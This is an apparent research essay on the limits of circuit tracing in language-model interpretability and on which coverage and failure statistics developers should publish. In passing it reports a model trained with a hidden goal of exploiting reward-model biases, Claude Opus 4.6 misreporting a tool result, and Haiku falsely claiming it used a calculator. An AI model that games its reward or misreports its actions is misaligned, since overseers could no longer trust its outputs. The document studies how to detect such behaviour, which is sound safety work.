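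This argument strongly supports publishing selected cases and using circuit tracing to find hypotheses. It gives weaker support for judging the method only by its discoveries, because people also use it to check particular models. When Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 had meant to misreport a tool's result, it had to explain that incident and couldn't switch to another prompt if tracing failed, the way a biologist can switch specimens.

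### Claims that a mechanism is common

One objection to generalising from selected prompts is that a model may handle them differently from the rest. Circuit tracing works best on short prompts about familiar things, where a single token settles the answer. Robert Hooke's observation of cells in cork illustrates the problem. Cork is easy to slice and its cells have clear walls, but they are dead and hollow, so someone who generalised from cork would have wrongly concluded that all cells are empty.

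In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves use the term "streetlight interpretability", which they credit to Casper, for studying AI systems only under ideal conditions. The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. They were mainly criticising work on toy models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) extends the worry to the whole field, warning that its narrow scope may lead to "cherry-picked" achievements.

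Haiku is a commercial model, but the prompts are short and the researchers chose them, so the criticism that researchers study only toys still partly holds. Lindsey and colleagues say their sample is biased, and it would be a mistake to treat the prompts they could explain as typical.

That mistake could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Haiku answers 30% of factual questions in two steps and the rest in ways that depend mostly on attention. Suppose the graphs are readable for 60% of the two-step answers and 10% of the others. The share of readable graphs is

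0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

and the share of readable graphs that show two steps is 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%. A reader who treated these graphs as typical would think that Haiku uses two steps more than twice as often as it really does.

In practice, a researcher wouldn't know how readable each kind of prompt is, only that a quarter of the graphs were readable and that 72% of those showed two steps. Haiku might use two steps on none of the unreadable prompts or on all of them, so the true share of prompts where it uses two steps could be anywhere from 18% to 93%. If 95% of the graphs had been readable, the same 72% would put the true share between 68% and 73%. The width of the range equals the failure rate, so if a method fails on most prompts, we can't learn much from it about how common a mechanism is unless we have reason to think the unreadable prompts resemble the readable ones.

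There is a little evidence that a graph can miss part of how a model produces an answer. When Kamath and colleagues added attention to their graphs, they found a mechanism behind a model's answers about bananas that the original graphs couldn't have shown.

This is only one example, and the team chose it. A better test would be to retrace a random sample of prompts on which the original graphs failed, this time including attention, and check how many of the mechanisms were already familiar from the earlier case studies. The selected cases would be a better guide than critics fear if most were familiar, but if most were new, the critics would be right that the explained cases differ in kind from the rest.

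### Counting without reading a graph

Researchers can sometimes measure how common something is without tracing every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The model tried to please reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. For example, it often ended a poem with a rhyme about the poem itself.

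The researchers found a feature for these biases and checked it on 100 short exchanges between a user and the assistant. It was active in all 100. If the true rate were below 97%, the chance of that result would be below 5%, so this is strong evidence that the feature is nearly always active in short conversations. When the researchers removed the conversation format and kept only the user's words, it was active in 1 of 100. A program can check whether a feature is active on any prompt, including prompts whose graphs nobody can read.

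However, an active feature may have little effect on the answer. When the user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", which is one of the biases. The bias features contributed only weakly to that answer, and several stronger pathways didn't depend on them. Suppressing the features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so they had some effect, but counting how often they were active wouldn't have shown how much. Counting also requires knowing which feature to count, and the researchers knew what to look for here because the goal had been deliberately put in the model.

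*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) studies models' behaviour, not their circuits, but it explains the limits of selected cases well. It tested whether changing one variable flipped a model's decision in cases selected for their behaviour. It notes that the flip rates show that a variable "can" govern decisions in those cases, but not how often it does.

### When does a circuit carry over to other prompts and models?

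To claim that a mechanism is common, researchers also need a way to tell whether two circuits are the same. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that interpretability researchers usually want to make general claims rather than describe a single case, but lack principles for deciding which other models a finding covers. He adds that including prompts as well as models would make it even harder to choose the right comparison group.

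Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond:

- They do the same job.
- They appear at similar points in training.
- They occupy similar layers.
- They connect to other parts of the model in similar ways.
- They correspond to similar regions of the model's weights.

Trott tested whether timing and position are consistent across models for attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token. He used four sizes of Pythia and nine versions of each, trained from different random starting weights. The heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied. A claim about when such heads form would therefore carry over to other Pythia models much better than a claim about which layer they are in. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show that they do the same job in each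 model.

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but that difference alone does not show that the models copy rare tokens in a different way.

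Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other kinds of token. The connections that seemed specific to one kind also helped on the others, and a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model except the smallest. The same tests detected the difference in small models known to use two different mechanisms, so they probably didn't just miss a similar difference in how the models copy.

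Lindsey and colleagues expect a similar problem with attribution graphs. A transcoder may split one concept into several narrower features, so two prompts can use the same mechanism through different features. The researchers therefore regard the generalisation they found as a lower bound. Comparing graphs feature by feature can make a mechanism look rarer than it is, whereas tracing only readable prompts can have the opposite effect.

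Comparisons can also make circuits look too similar. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from two versions of a model trained on simple logic proofs, one with 75% of its weights set to zero. They listed the top ten attention heads from each version, but many heads had tied scores. The two lists overlapped a lot when the researchers broke ties by a fixed rule, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. If the same 30 heads tie for the last five places in both versions and the program always takes the first five in order, it will pick the same five each time.

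Evidence is mixed on how well a circuit generalizes across prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give a model examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that describe the task in words. On average, the two styles shared 73% of the attention heads identified as representing the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a program that groups prompts by their circuits without knowing which task they come from. On GPT-2, the program separated the two-person and three-person versions of the "Mary" task, but it grouped versions of some other tasks together. Franco and colleagues found distinct families of circuits even within the two-person version.

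Given the result on copying, we can't conclude from separate groups alone that the model uses separate mechanisms. To test for that, researchers would have to try a circuit from one group on prompts from another. A circuit can also fail on prompts from its own task. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the known circuit for the "Mary" task failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

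A circuit that works on many prompts may still not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers remove the circuit for one task and, separately, the circuits for other tasks. If removing the addition circuit harms addition no more than removing the circuit for naming capitals does, the "addition circuit" is probably a part of the model that many tasks need.

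### Claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent

Haiku's other answer about the cosine of 23423 shows why it is hard to establish that a computation is absent. Without a hint from the user, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku seemed to be guessing. But Lindsey and colleagues write that they can't rule out computations that the method missed. For example, Haiku might have favoured digits that are more likely for the cosine of a random number.

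A hidden calculation would be harmless here, but the same uncertainty matters much more if someone wants to show that a model has no hidden goals. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't establish this, because they show only what a model does in the test, not what it represents internally. It also considers the objection that interpretability is too immature to help and might only give weak assurances "a veneer of causal explanation". Both points seem partly right. Evidence about a model's internals is the right kind for this question, but circuit tracing doesn't yet provide enough of it.

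This is partly because a correct explanation can be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an analysis can find one computation that contributes to a behaviour and miss others. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways on almost every prompt they investigated, so a graph that shows an innocent reason for an answer doesn't rule out a second, hidden one.

Anthropic's researchers write that they may "get lucky" and catch some problems with their method, but that they would very likely miss important ones. If a developer used the method in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and found no problem, they think this would give only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

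Bayes' rule shows how modest the update could be. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous before the investigation, and d the chance that the method catches the problem if there is one. If the method never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model is dangerous after a clean result is

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p))

Suppose p is 10%. With a 25% chance of catching the problem, a clean result lowers the probability to

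0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 0.075 / 0.975 ≈ 7.7%

With a 95% chance, it lowers it to

0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) = 0.005 / 0.905 ≈ 0.6%

The weaker method moves the estimate by about two percentage points, which would rarely change a decision about whether to release a model.

The 25% chance of catching a problem is only an illustration. It doesn't come from Anthropic's figure of about a quarter, which is the share of prompts on which graphs gave satisfying insight. The real chance could be lower, because a dangerous mechanism might be active only on prompts that nobody thought to trace, or a readable graph might show a harmless pathway and miss the dangerous one. It could also be higher, because a researcher might notice a feature for deception in an otherwise unreadable graph.

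Finding a problem can tell us more than finding nothing. Suppose the method catches 25% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A clean result would then lower the probability of danger from 10% to about 8%, but a flag would raise it to

0.10 × 0.25 / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 36%

So a method that is nearly useless for showing that a model is safe can still be worth using to look for problems.

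The failures are probably not independent, since many have the same cause, so tracing more prompts helps less than it otherwise would. If they were independent, a 25% chance of catching the problem on each prompt would give a 94% chance over ten prompts, and a clean result on all ten would lower the probability of danger from 10% to 0.6%. Suppose instead that half of all dangerous mechanisms work through attention in a way the graphs can never show, and that the method has a 50% chance per prompt of catching the rest. The chance of catching the problem on the first prompt is still 25%, but the overall chance never rises above 50%, however many prompts the researchers trace. Clean results then can't lower the probability of danger below 5.3%.

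To measure d, researchers would need to build models with known problems and have other people look for them without knowing what they are. The hidden-goal study used such a model, but the researchers knew about the goal when they traced it. They say they also had a clear guess about what they would find in their chain-of-thought experiments, so the results don't show how the method would do in a harder audit.

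A blind test would have to be fairly large to support a strong claim. If the chance of catching a problem were 95%, a team would find all of 20 planted problems about 36% of the time, so 20 out of 20 would not show that the chance is above 95%. The team would have to find 59 out of 59 to be 95% confident that the chance is at least 95%. Finding all 59 would justify giving much more weight to a clean graph, while finding only 15 would confirm that a clean graph should lead to only a modest update.

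Even a perfect score might not carry over to problems that arise by accident. In the hidden-goal study, the training data included documents that described the biases, which probably helped the transcoder learn a feature for them. Lindsey and colleagues say it is an open question whether their methods could find subtler goals that no particular document describes.

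## Which coverage and failure statistics should a claim about a closed model carry?

When a developer publishes a circuit in a closed model, readers can't trace other prompts to find out how often the method fails, so the developer has to report the failure rates. Interpretability researchers haven't agreed on which statistics to report, but two overlapping groups have proposed standards for the field as a whole.

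*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper showed that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want researchers to build up shared guidelines for auditing such claims. To prevent cherry-picking, for example, they suggest evaluating a method on random or complete sets of data and reporting negative cases. As precedents, they cite MIAME, a standard in biology for the minimum that a report on a microarray experiment must contain for others to interpret and reproduce it, and GRADE, a framework clinicians use to rate the certainty of medical evidence.

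The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes a similar complaint. It observes that researchers often report results on carefully selected examples and may leave out negative results, failure cases and coverage statistics. It proposes evaluating every method on five dimensions:

- whether its importance scores match the effects of interventions
- how much of the behaviour it explains
- whether its findings survive changes such as a new random seed or a reworded prompt
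- whether the parts it identifies cause the behaviour
- whether people understand the explanation and can use it

The survey describes proposals like the one by Lan and colleagues as largely conceptual, and gives its own formulas. The two proposals are not independent, since Lan, Oozeer and Barez worked on both.

Neither group wrote its proposal for closed models. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where people post replications, criticisms and failed attempts, and argue that this suits interpretability because the field doesn't rely heavily on closed institutions. The platform would work for Gemma, but nobody outside Anthropic could post a replication of a trace on Haiku. The two proposals cover how researchers should choose prompts, define success and test explanations. Neither recommends publishing counts at every stage, the spread of graph scores, the influence lost to pruning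 or the time per graph. The case for publishing these as well is an inference from how circuit tracing fails.

### Counts at every stage

In an invented example, a team draws 200 prompts. Its program computes graphs for 180 of them and runs out of memory on the rest. The researchers judge 50 of the graphs satisfying and test 40 of those by intervention. In 34 of the tests, the result agrees with the graph.

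| Stage | Prompts left | Share of previous stage | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn | 200 | | 100% |
| Graph computed | 180 | 90% | 90% |
| Judged satisfying | 50 | 28% | 25% |
| Tested | 40 | 80% | 20% |
| Confirmed | 34 | 85% | 17% |

The team could truthfully report a success rate of 85%, which helps readers decide whether to believe a satisfying graph, or 17%, which helps them judge whether the method will explain a new prompt. A reader who saw only the 85% would be far too optimistic about new prompts, and one who saw only the 17% might dismiss graphs that are mostly right.

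Each stage also exposes a different problem. Prompts lost at the first step probably failed because of software limits, and better engineering could recover them. When people can't interpret a graph, the likely causes are missing attention, error nodes or the graph's size. Graphs that fail their tests are the most worrying, because researchers would have believed them without the tests.

Nobody tested ten of the satisfying graphs, so the method could have explained anywhere from 17% of the 200 prompts, if none of the ten were right, to 22% (44 prompts), if all were. The team may have tested the clearest graphs first, in which case fewer than 85% of the other ten would probably be right. Randomly choosing which 40 graphs to test would avoid this problem.

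Developers can report how many transcripts they tried to trace and how many of the graphs they could read, even when they can't sample at random. For example, Anthropic could have reported these counts for the Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts with misreported tool results. One readable graph from one attempt is better evidence about the recurring behaviour than one from thirty, because the 29 unreadable cases might have had a different cause.

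### How many prompts, and how to choose them

A success rate from a small sample is imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to show by how much. If researchers repeatedly drew random samples and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a measured rate p from n prompts, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

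For 10 successes in 40 prompts, this gives

(0.25 + 0.048 ± 0.143) / 1.096, or 14% to 40%

If a method succeeds on 10 of 40 prompts, its measured success rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. With 100 successes in 400 prompts, the rate is the same, but the interval is 21% to 29%. If a new version of the method tested on 40 prompts succeeded on 14, the apparent improvement from 25% to 35% could easily be luck.

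Estimating success rates for each kind of prompt takes a larger sample than estimating one overall rate. A team that divides 400 prompts equally among ten kinds has 40 of each, so for a kind with a 25% success rate, the 95% confidence interval is 14% to 40%. The team could get more prompts of each kind by using fewer, broader kinds, such as factual questions, multiple-choice questions and refusals. Even a rough rate for each kind would be more useful than a precise average over all prompts.

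The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If researchers pick 400 prompts that they expect to work, they get a precise success rate for prompts of that kind, which may not hold for others. The interval also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 400 prompts are ten wordings each of 40 questions, and the wordings of a question mostly succeed or fail together, they provide little more information than 40 prompts would.

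Developers should publish a reproducible rule for sampling prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did this when they compared their replacement model with the 18-layer model. Estimating a success rate for an assistant like Haiku would require prompts that resemble its real use.

The rule also has to specify which token of the answer to trace. Most tokens in a long answer are easy to predict, so a randomly chosen one would often be a word like "the". But if researchers choose the token after looking at the graphs, they can pick the one that gives the most appealing explanation. They could instead decide in advance to trace the option letter in a multiple-choice answer and the first word of a refusal.

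### What counts as a success

The survey's recommended protocol starts with defining the behaviour to be explained and setting clear criteria for success. For circuit tracing, a team could count a graph as satisfying only if a researcher can use it within an hour to write down a path from the prompt to the answer and predict the result of an intervention. The team would have to choose this criterion before seeing any graphs, because someone who has spent an hour on a confusing graph could otherwise decide that a partial explanation is good enough.

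Researchers can apply the same criterion differently. Suppose two researchers judge the same 100 graphs and each accepts 25, but only 15 of those are the same. Each then accepts 10 graphs that the other rejects, and both reject 65, so they agree on 15 + 65 = 80 of the 100.

Agreement of 80% sounds high, but two people who each accepted a quarter of the graphs at random would often agree too, mostly by rejecting the same ones. The expected agreement would be

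0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625

Cohen's kappa, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests for measuring whether people interpret an explanation consistently, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two raters are about halfway between. Each accepted 25 of the 100 graphs and would report a 25% success rate. The rate would be 15% if both had to accept a graph and 35% if either were enough. Each accepted ten graphs that the other rejected, so those ten were matters of taste, which neither rater could discover by working alone.

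At least one rater should not have helped build the method. The survey notes that interpretability researchers may understand explanations that experts in the subject don't, and vice versa. A doctor might therefore find a graph of a medical diagnosis much less satisfying than the team that drew it does.

The survey also proposes measuring how much an explanation helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs, which doesn't depend on whether they find it satisfying. Some people make predictions with the explanation and some without it, and the explanation's usefulness is the difference in accuracy. If people with a graph predict 36 of 50 answers correctly and people without one predict 28 of 50, the graph adds 16 percentage points. This test would catch graphs that look clear but don't help people predict the model's behavior. It would still miss some graphs with the wrong mechanism,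 because people can predict the model's answers from a graph that skips a step. To catch those, people would also have to predict the results of interventions.

### Graph scores, interventions and time

An average graph score can hide a large group of unusable graphs. A developer could instead publish the median and the lowest tenth of the completeness and replacement scores for all the prompts it traced, including the ones it gave up on. This takes almost no extra work once the developer has computed the graphs.

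Comparing the scores of accepted and rejected graphs would also help explain the failures. If the rejected graphs had a median completeness of 0.55 and the accepted ones 0.80, error nodes would be a likely cause, and a better transcoder might help. If both medians were 0.80, the cause would more likely be something the scores don't measure, such as attention.

The scores should cover the graph that readers see as well as the one the program first computed. Lindsey and colleagues pruned the published Haiku graphs further to make them easier to explore, after tagging some key nodes to be kept. They also merged the error nodes from all layers into one per token position. These choices are sensible for a display, but they mean that the graph partly reflects what the researchers already considered important. Completeness scores before and after the extra pruning would show how much it removed.

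Developers should publish how many interventions they tried, how many agreed with the graph, and what counted as agreement, because some predictions are much easier to get right by luck than others. They should also choose the intervention layers and strengths by a fixed rule or publish the results for every setting they tried, since Ameisen and colleagues often used the layer range with the largest effect.

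Both proposals ask researchers to compare their results with a baseline. Lan and colleagues recommend running a method on cases where it should find nothing, such as a randomised model, and the survey suggests also removing random components of the same size. If 34 of 40 interventions make the answer less likely, as the graphs predict, but suppressing random groups of features of the same size does so in 28 of 40 cases, most of the successes are weak evidence for the graphs.

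Correlations between predicted and measured effects, like the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues report, can also be high when the predictions are far off. Suppose graphs predict that three interventions will lower an answer's probability by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points, and the real drops are 20, 40 and 60. The correlation is perfect, although every prediction is half the real value. The survey therefore suggests also reporting the average size of the error, which is 20 points in this example.

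A mechanism may also matter for one wording of a question and not for others. To measure this, the survey compares the effect of an intervention across rewordings of the same prompt:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effects) / (average squared effect)

Suppose suppressing the Texas features lowers the probability of "Austin" by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on three wordings of a prompt. The consistency, which is one minus the variance of the drops divided by their mean square, is 1 − 0.027/0.387 ≈ 0.93. If the drops were 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, it would be about 0.49, and a case study based on the first wording would overstate the effect on the other two.

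Developers should also report how long people spent on each graph, including abandoned ones. For example, they could give the share of graphs that people found satisfying after ten minutes, one hour and two hours. If the share were still rising quickly at two hours, the method could explain more prompts than the success rate suggests, but only for people who can spend longer on each graph. If it levelled off after ten minutes, working longer on a difficult graph would rarely help.

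### What Anthropic disclosed about Haiku

The table compares these statistics with what Anthropic published about Haiku in March 2025.

| Statistic | What Anthropic published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | About a quarter of the prompts tried | Given |
| How the team drew prompts | Nothing about the prompts tried, only that the case studies are successes | Missing |
| Number of prompts, with counts at each stage | None | Missing |
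| Success standard fixed beforehand | "Satisfying insight", without a definition | Missing |
| Agreement between raters | None | Missing |
| Success by kind of prompt | The kinds that fail, without rates | Partly given |
| Spread of graph scores | None for Haiku | Missing |
| Influence lost to pruning | Measured on the 18-layer model; the extra pruning for Haiku described, without scores | Partly given |
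| Labels fixed before interventions | Yes, for features and supernodes | Given |
| Interventions tried and agreeing | Results for the case studies; failures "uncommon", without a count | Partly given |
| Time per graph | Ten minutes to two hours when the method works | Partly given |

Anthropic reported two of the eleven items, partly reported four and left out five. This is a strict standard to apply in hindsight, because neither proposal existed in March 2025 and nobody expected such a list.

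Some of the missing items would be harder to supply than others. Computing scores for every Haiku graph only requires running a program. Counting the prompts is easy if a team logs them from the start, but very hard afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues say the success rate is difficult to quantify precisely, which may mean that nobody kept a log. Measuring agreement would require a new study in which several people judge the same graphs.

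### Could publishing these numbers do harm?

Ameisen and colleagues write that interpretability is ultimately a qualitative property, best judged by looking at the features in action. This is a good reason to publish both the graphs and how often raters agree, since a rate on its own can make a subjective judgement look objective. Readers can tell from a kappa of 0.47 that the judgement is partly a matter of taste, but not from "about a quarter" alone. Anthropic has already published a rate based on that judgement, so the remaining question is whether to report an error estimate with it.

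Developers might also start trying to improve the numbers instead of the explanations. Ameisen and colleagues found, for example, that larger transcoders raised the graph scores but predicted the model's responses to changes slightly less well. A developer under pressure to report a high success rate could trace easier prompts or accept weaker explanations.

Publishing several numbers together makes some of this visible. Suppose the team that accepted 50 of 200 prompts relaxes its standard and accepts 90, raising its success rate from 25% to 45%. If only 18 of 40 tests now agree with the graphs, the expected number of correct graphs is 90 × 0.45 ≈ 41, compared with 50 × 0.85 ≈ 43 before. Readers can see that the relaxed standard added 40 graphs but did not increase the expected number of correct ones.

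This doesn't stop a team from choosing easy prompts, and pressure for a high rate could lead researchers to avoid difficult behaviours such as jailbreaks, even though explaining one jailbreak may be worth more than explaining a hundred prompts about capital cities. Separate rates for each kind of prompt would reduce that pressure, since a low rate on jailbreaks wouldn't lower the others. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimum requirements, and warn that a study can pass a checklist and gain a false sense of rigour. The survey also concedes that its thresholds for success may be arbitrary. A list of statistics to report avoids part of this problem, because a developer can meet the requirement by reporting any success rate, whether 5% or 60%.

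### Can software do the labelling?

The most practical objection is the time required. At an hour and a half per graph, one person would need 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to judge 400 graphs. A second rater doubles that, and tests by intervention add more. A team could settle for 100 graphs, which would take each rater 150 hours. If 25 of them were successes, the interval would be 18% to 34%. This is a lot of work for a research team, but not prohibitive for a company that relies on the method to investigate its models.

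In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate grouping and labelling on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their system traces neurons instead of transcoder features. It calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to each neuron's activity and how much that neuron contributed to each likely answer, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects.

A language model writes several candidate descriptions of each group. Another model, given only the description, predicts which words activate the group or which answers the group promotes. Each description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the measured values, and the system keeps the highest-scoring description.

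Arora and colleagues used the same score to compare human and automatic labels for eight groups from the task of naming state capitals, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Human and automatic labels averaged about the same on the words that activate a group (0.78 and 0.77), but automatic labels averaged higher on the answers a group promotes (0.81, against 0.65 for human labels). For the "say Austin" group, though, the human label scored 0.67 on activating words and the automatic one 0.44.

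These results suggest that software can label groups about as well as people on this task, but the comparison favours the software somewhat. The software chose among several candidates using the same score that measured the result, whereas people usually write labels to be useful to a reader. The prompts also come from one of the field's most studied tasks, so labelling could be much harder on an unfamiliar prompt.

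The groups themselves are less convincing, and a researcher still has to choose how many there are. Arora and colleagues measured how well separated the groups are on a scale from −1 to 1. Their method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, so many neurons would fit about as well in a neighbouring group. Because their system also holds attention fixed, it can write good labels for a graph that misses the most important step. A high label score therefore doesn't mean that the graph explains the answer.

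Software could still reduce the cost of estimating a success rate if people check a sample of its judgements. Suppose a program accepts 120 of 400 graphs and rejects 280. People then check 50 random graphs from each group, and find that 35 of the accepted ones and 5 of the rejected ones are satisfying. The estimated success rate is

(120 × 0.70 + 280 × 0.10) / 400 = 28%

This takes 100 human judgements instead of 400. It also corrects for graphs the program wrongly accepts or rejects, which would matter if the program accepted graphs because their labels read well. Nobody has tested this combination on attribution graphs, and the estimate is only as accurate as the judgements of the people who check the sample.

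### Prompts chosen by outsiders

A developer could publish complete statistics about a closed model and still be wrong or dishonest, and outsiders couldn't repeat its measurements. But outsiders could remove one source of bias by choosing the prompts. An independent group could write 200 prompts, or draw them at random from a large public collection, and send them to the developer after it has finalized its transcoder and success standard. The developer would then publish the graphs for all 200, including the unreadable ones.

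If the developer returned only 150 of the 200 graphs, everyone would see that 50 were missing. It might have good reasons to withhold some, such as those with features that would help someone build a weapon, but it could say how many it withheld and why. Outsiders could also judge the graphs, which would give a success rate that doesn't depend on the people who built the method. Anthropic's published graphs for Haiku already include text snippets for each feature, so raters would have most of what they need.

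It would be better to test the method on two samples of prompts than on one. A random sample of ordinary prompts would show how often it works in general, and difficult prompts written by outsiders looking for its limits would show where it breaks down. The success rate on the difficult prompts could be far lower.

Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer computed the graphs correctly and reported its interventions accurately, since checking either requires access to the model's internal activity. But some graphs predict how the model will respond to a changed prompt, as in the cosine example. If a developer published such a prediction with each satisfying graph, anyone could test it while the developer keeps that version of the model available.
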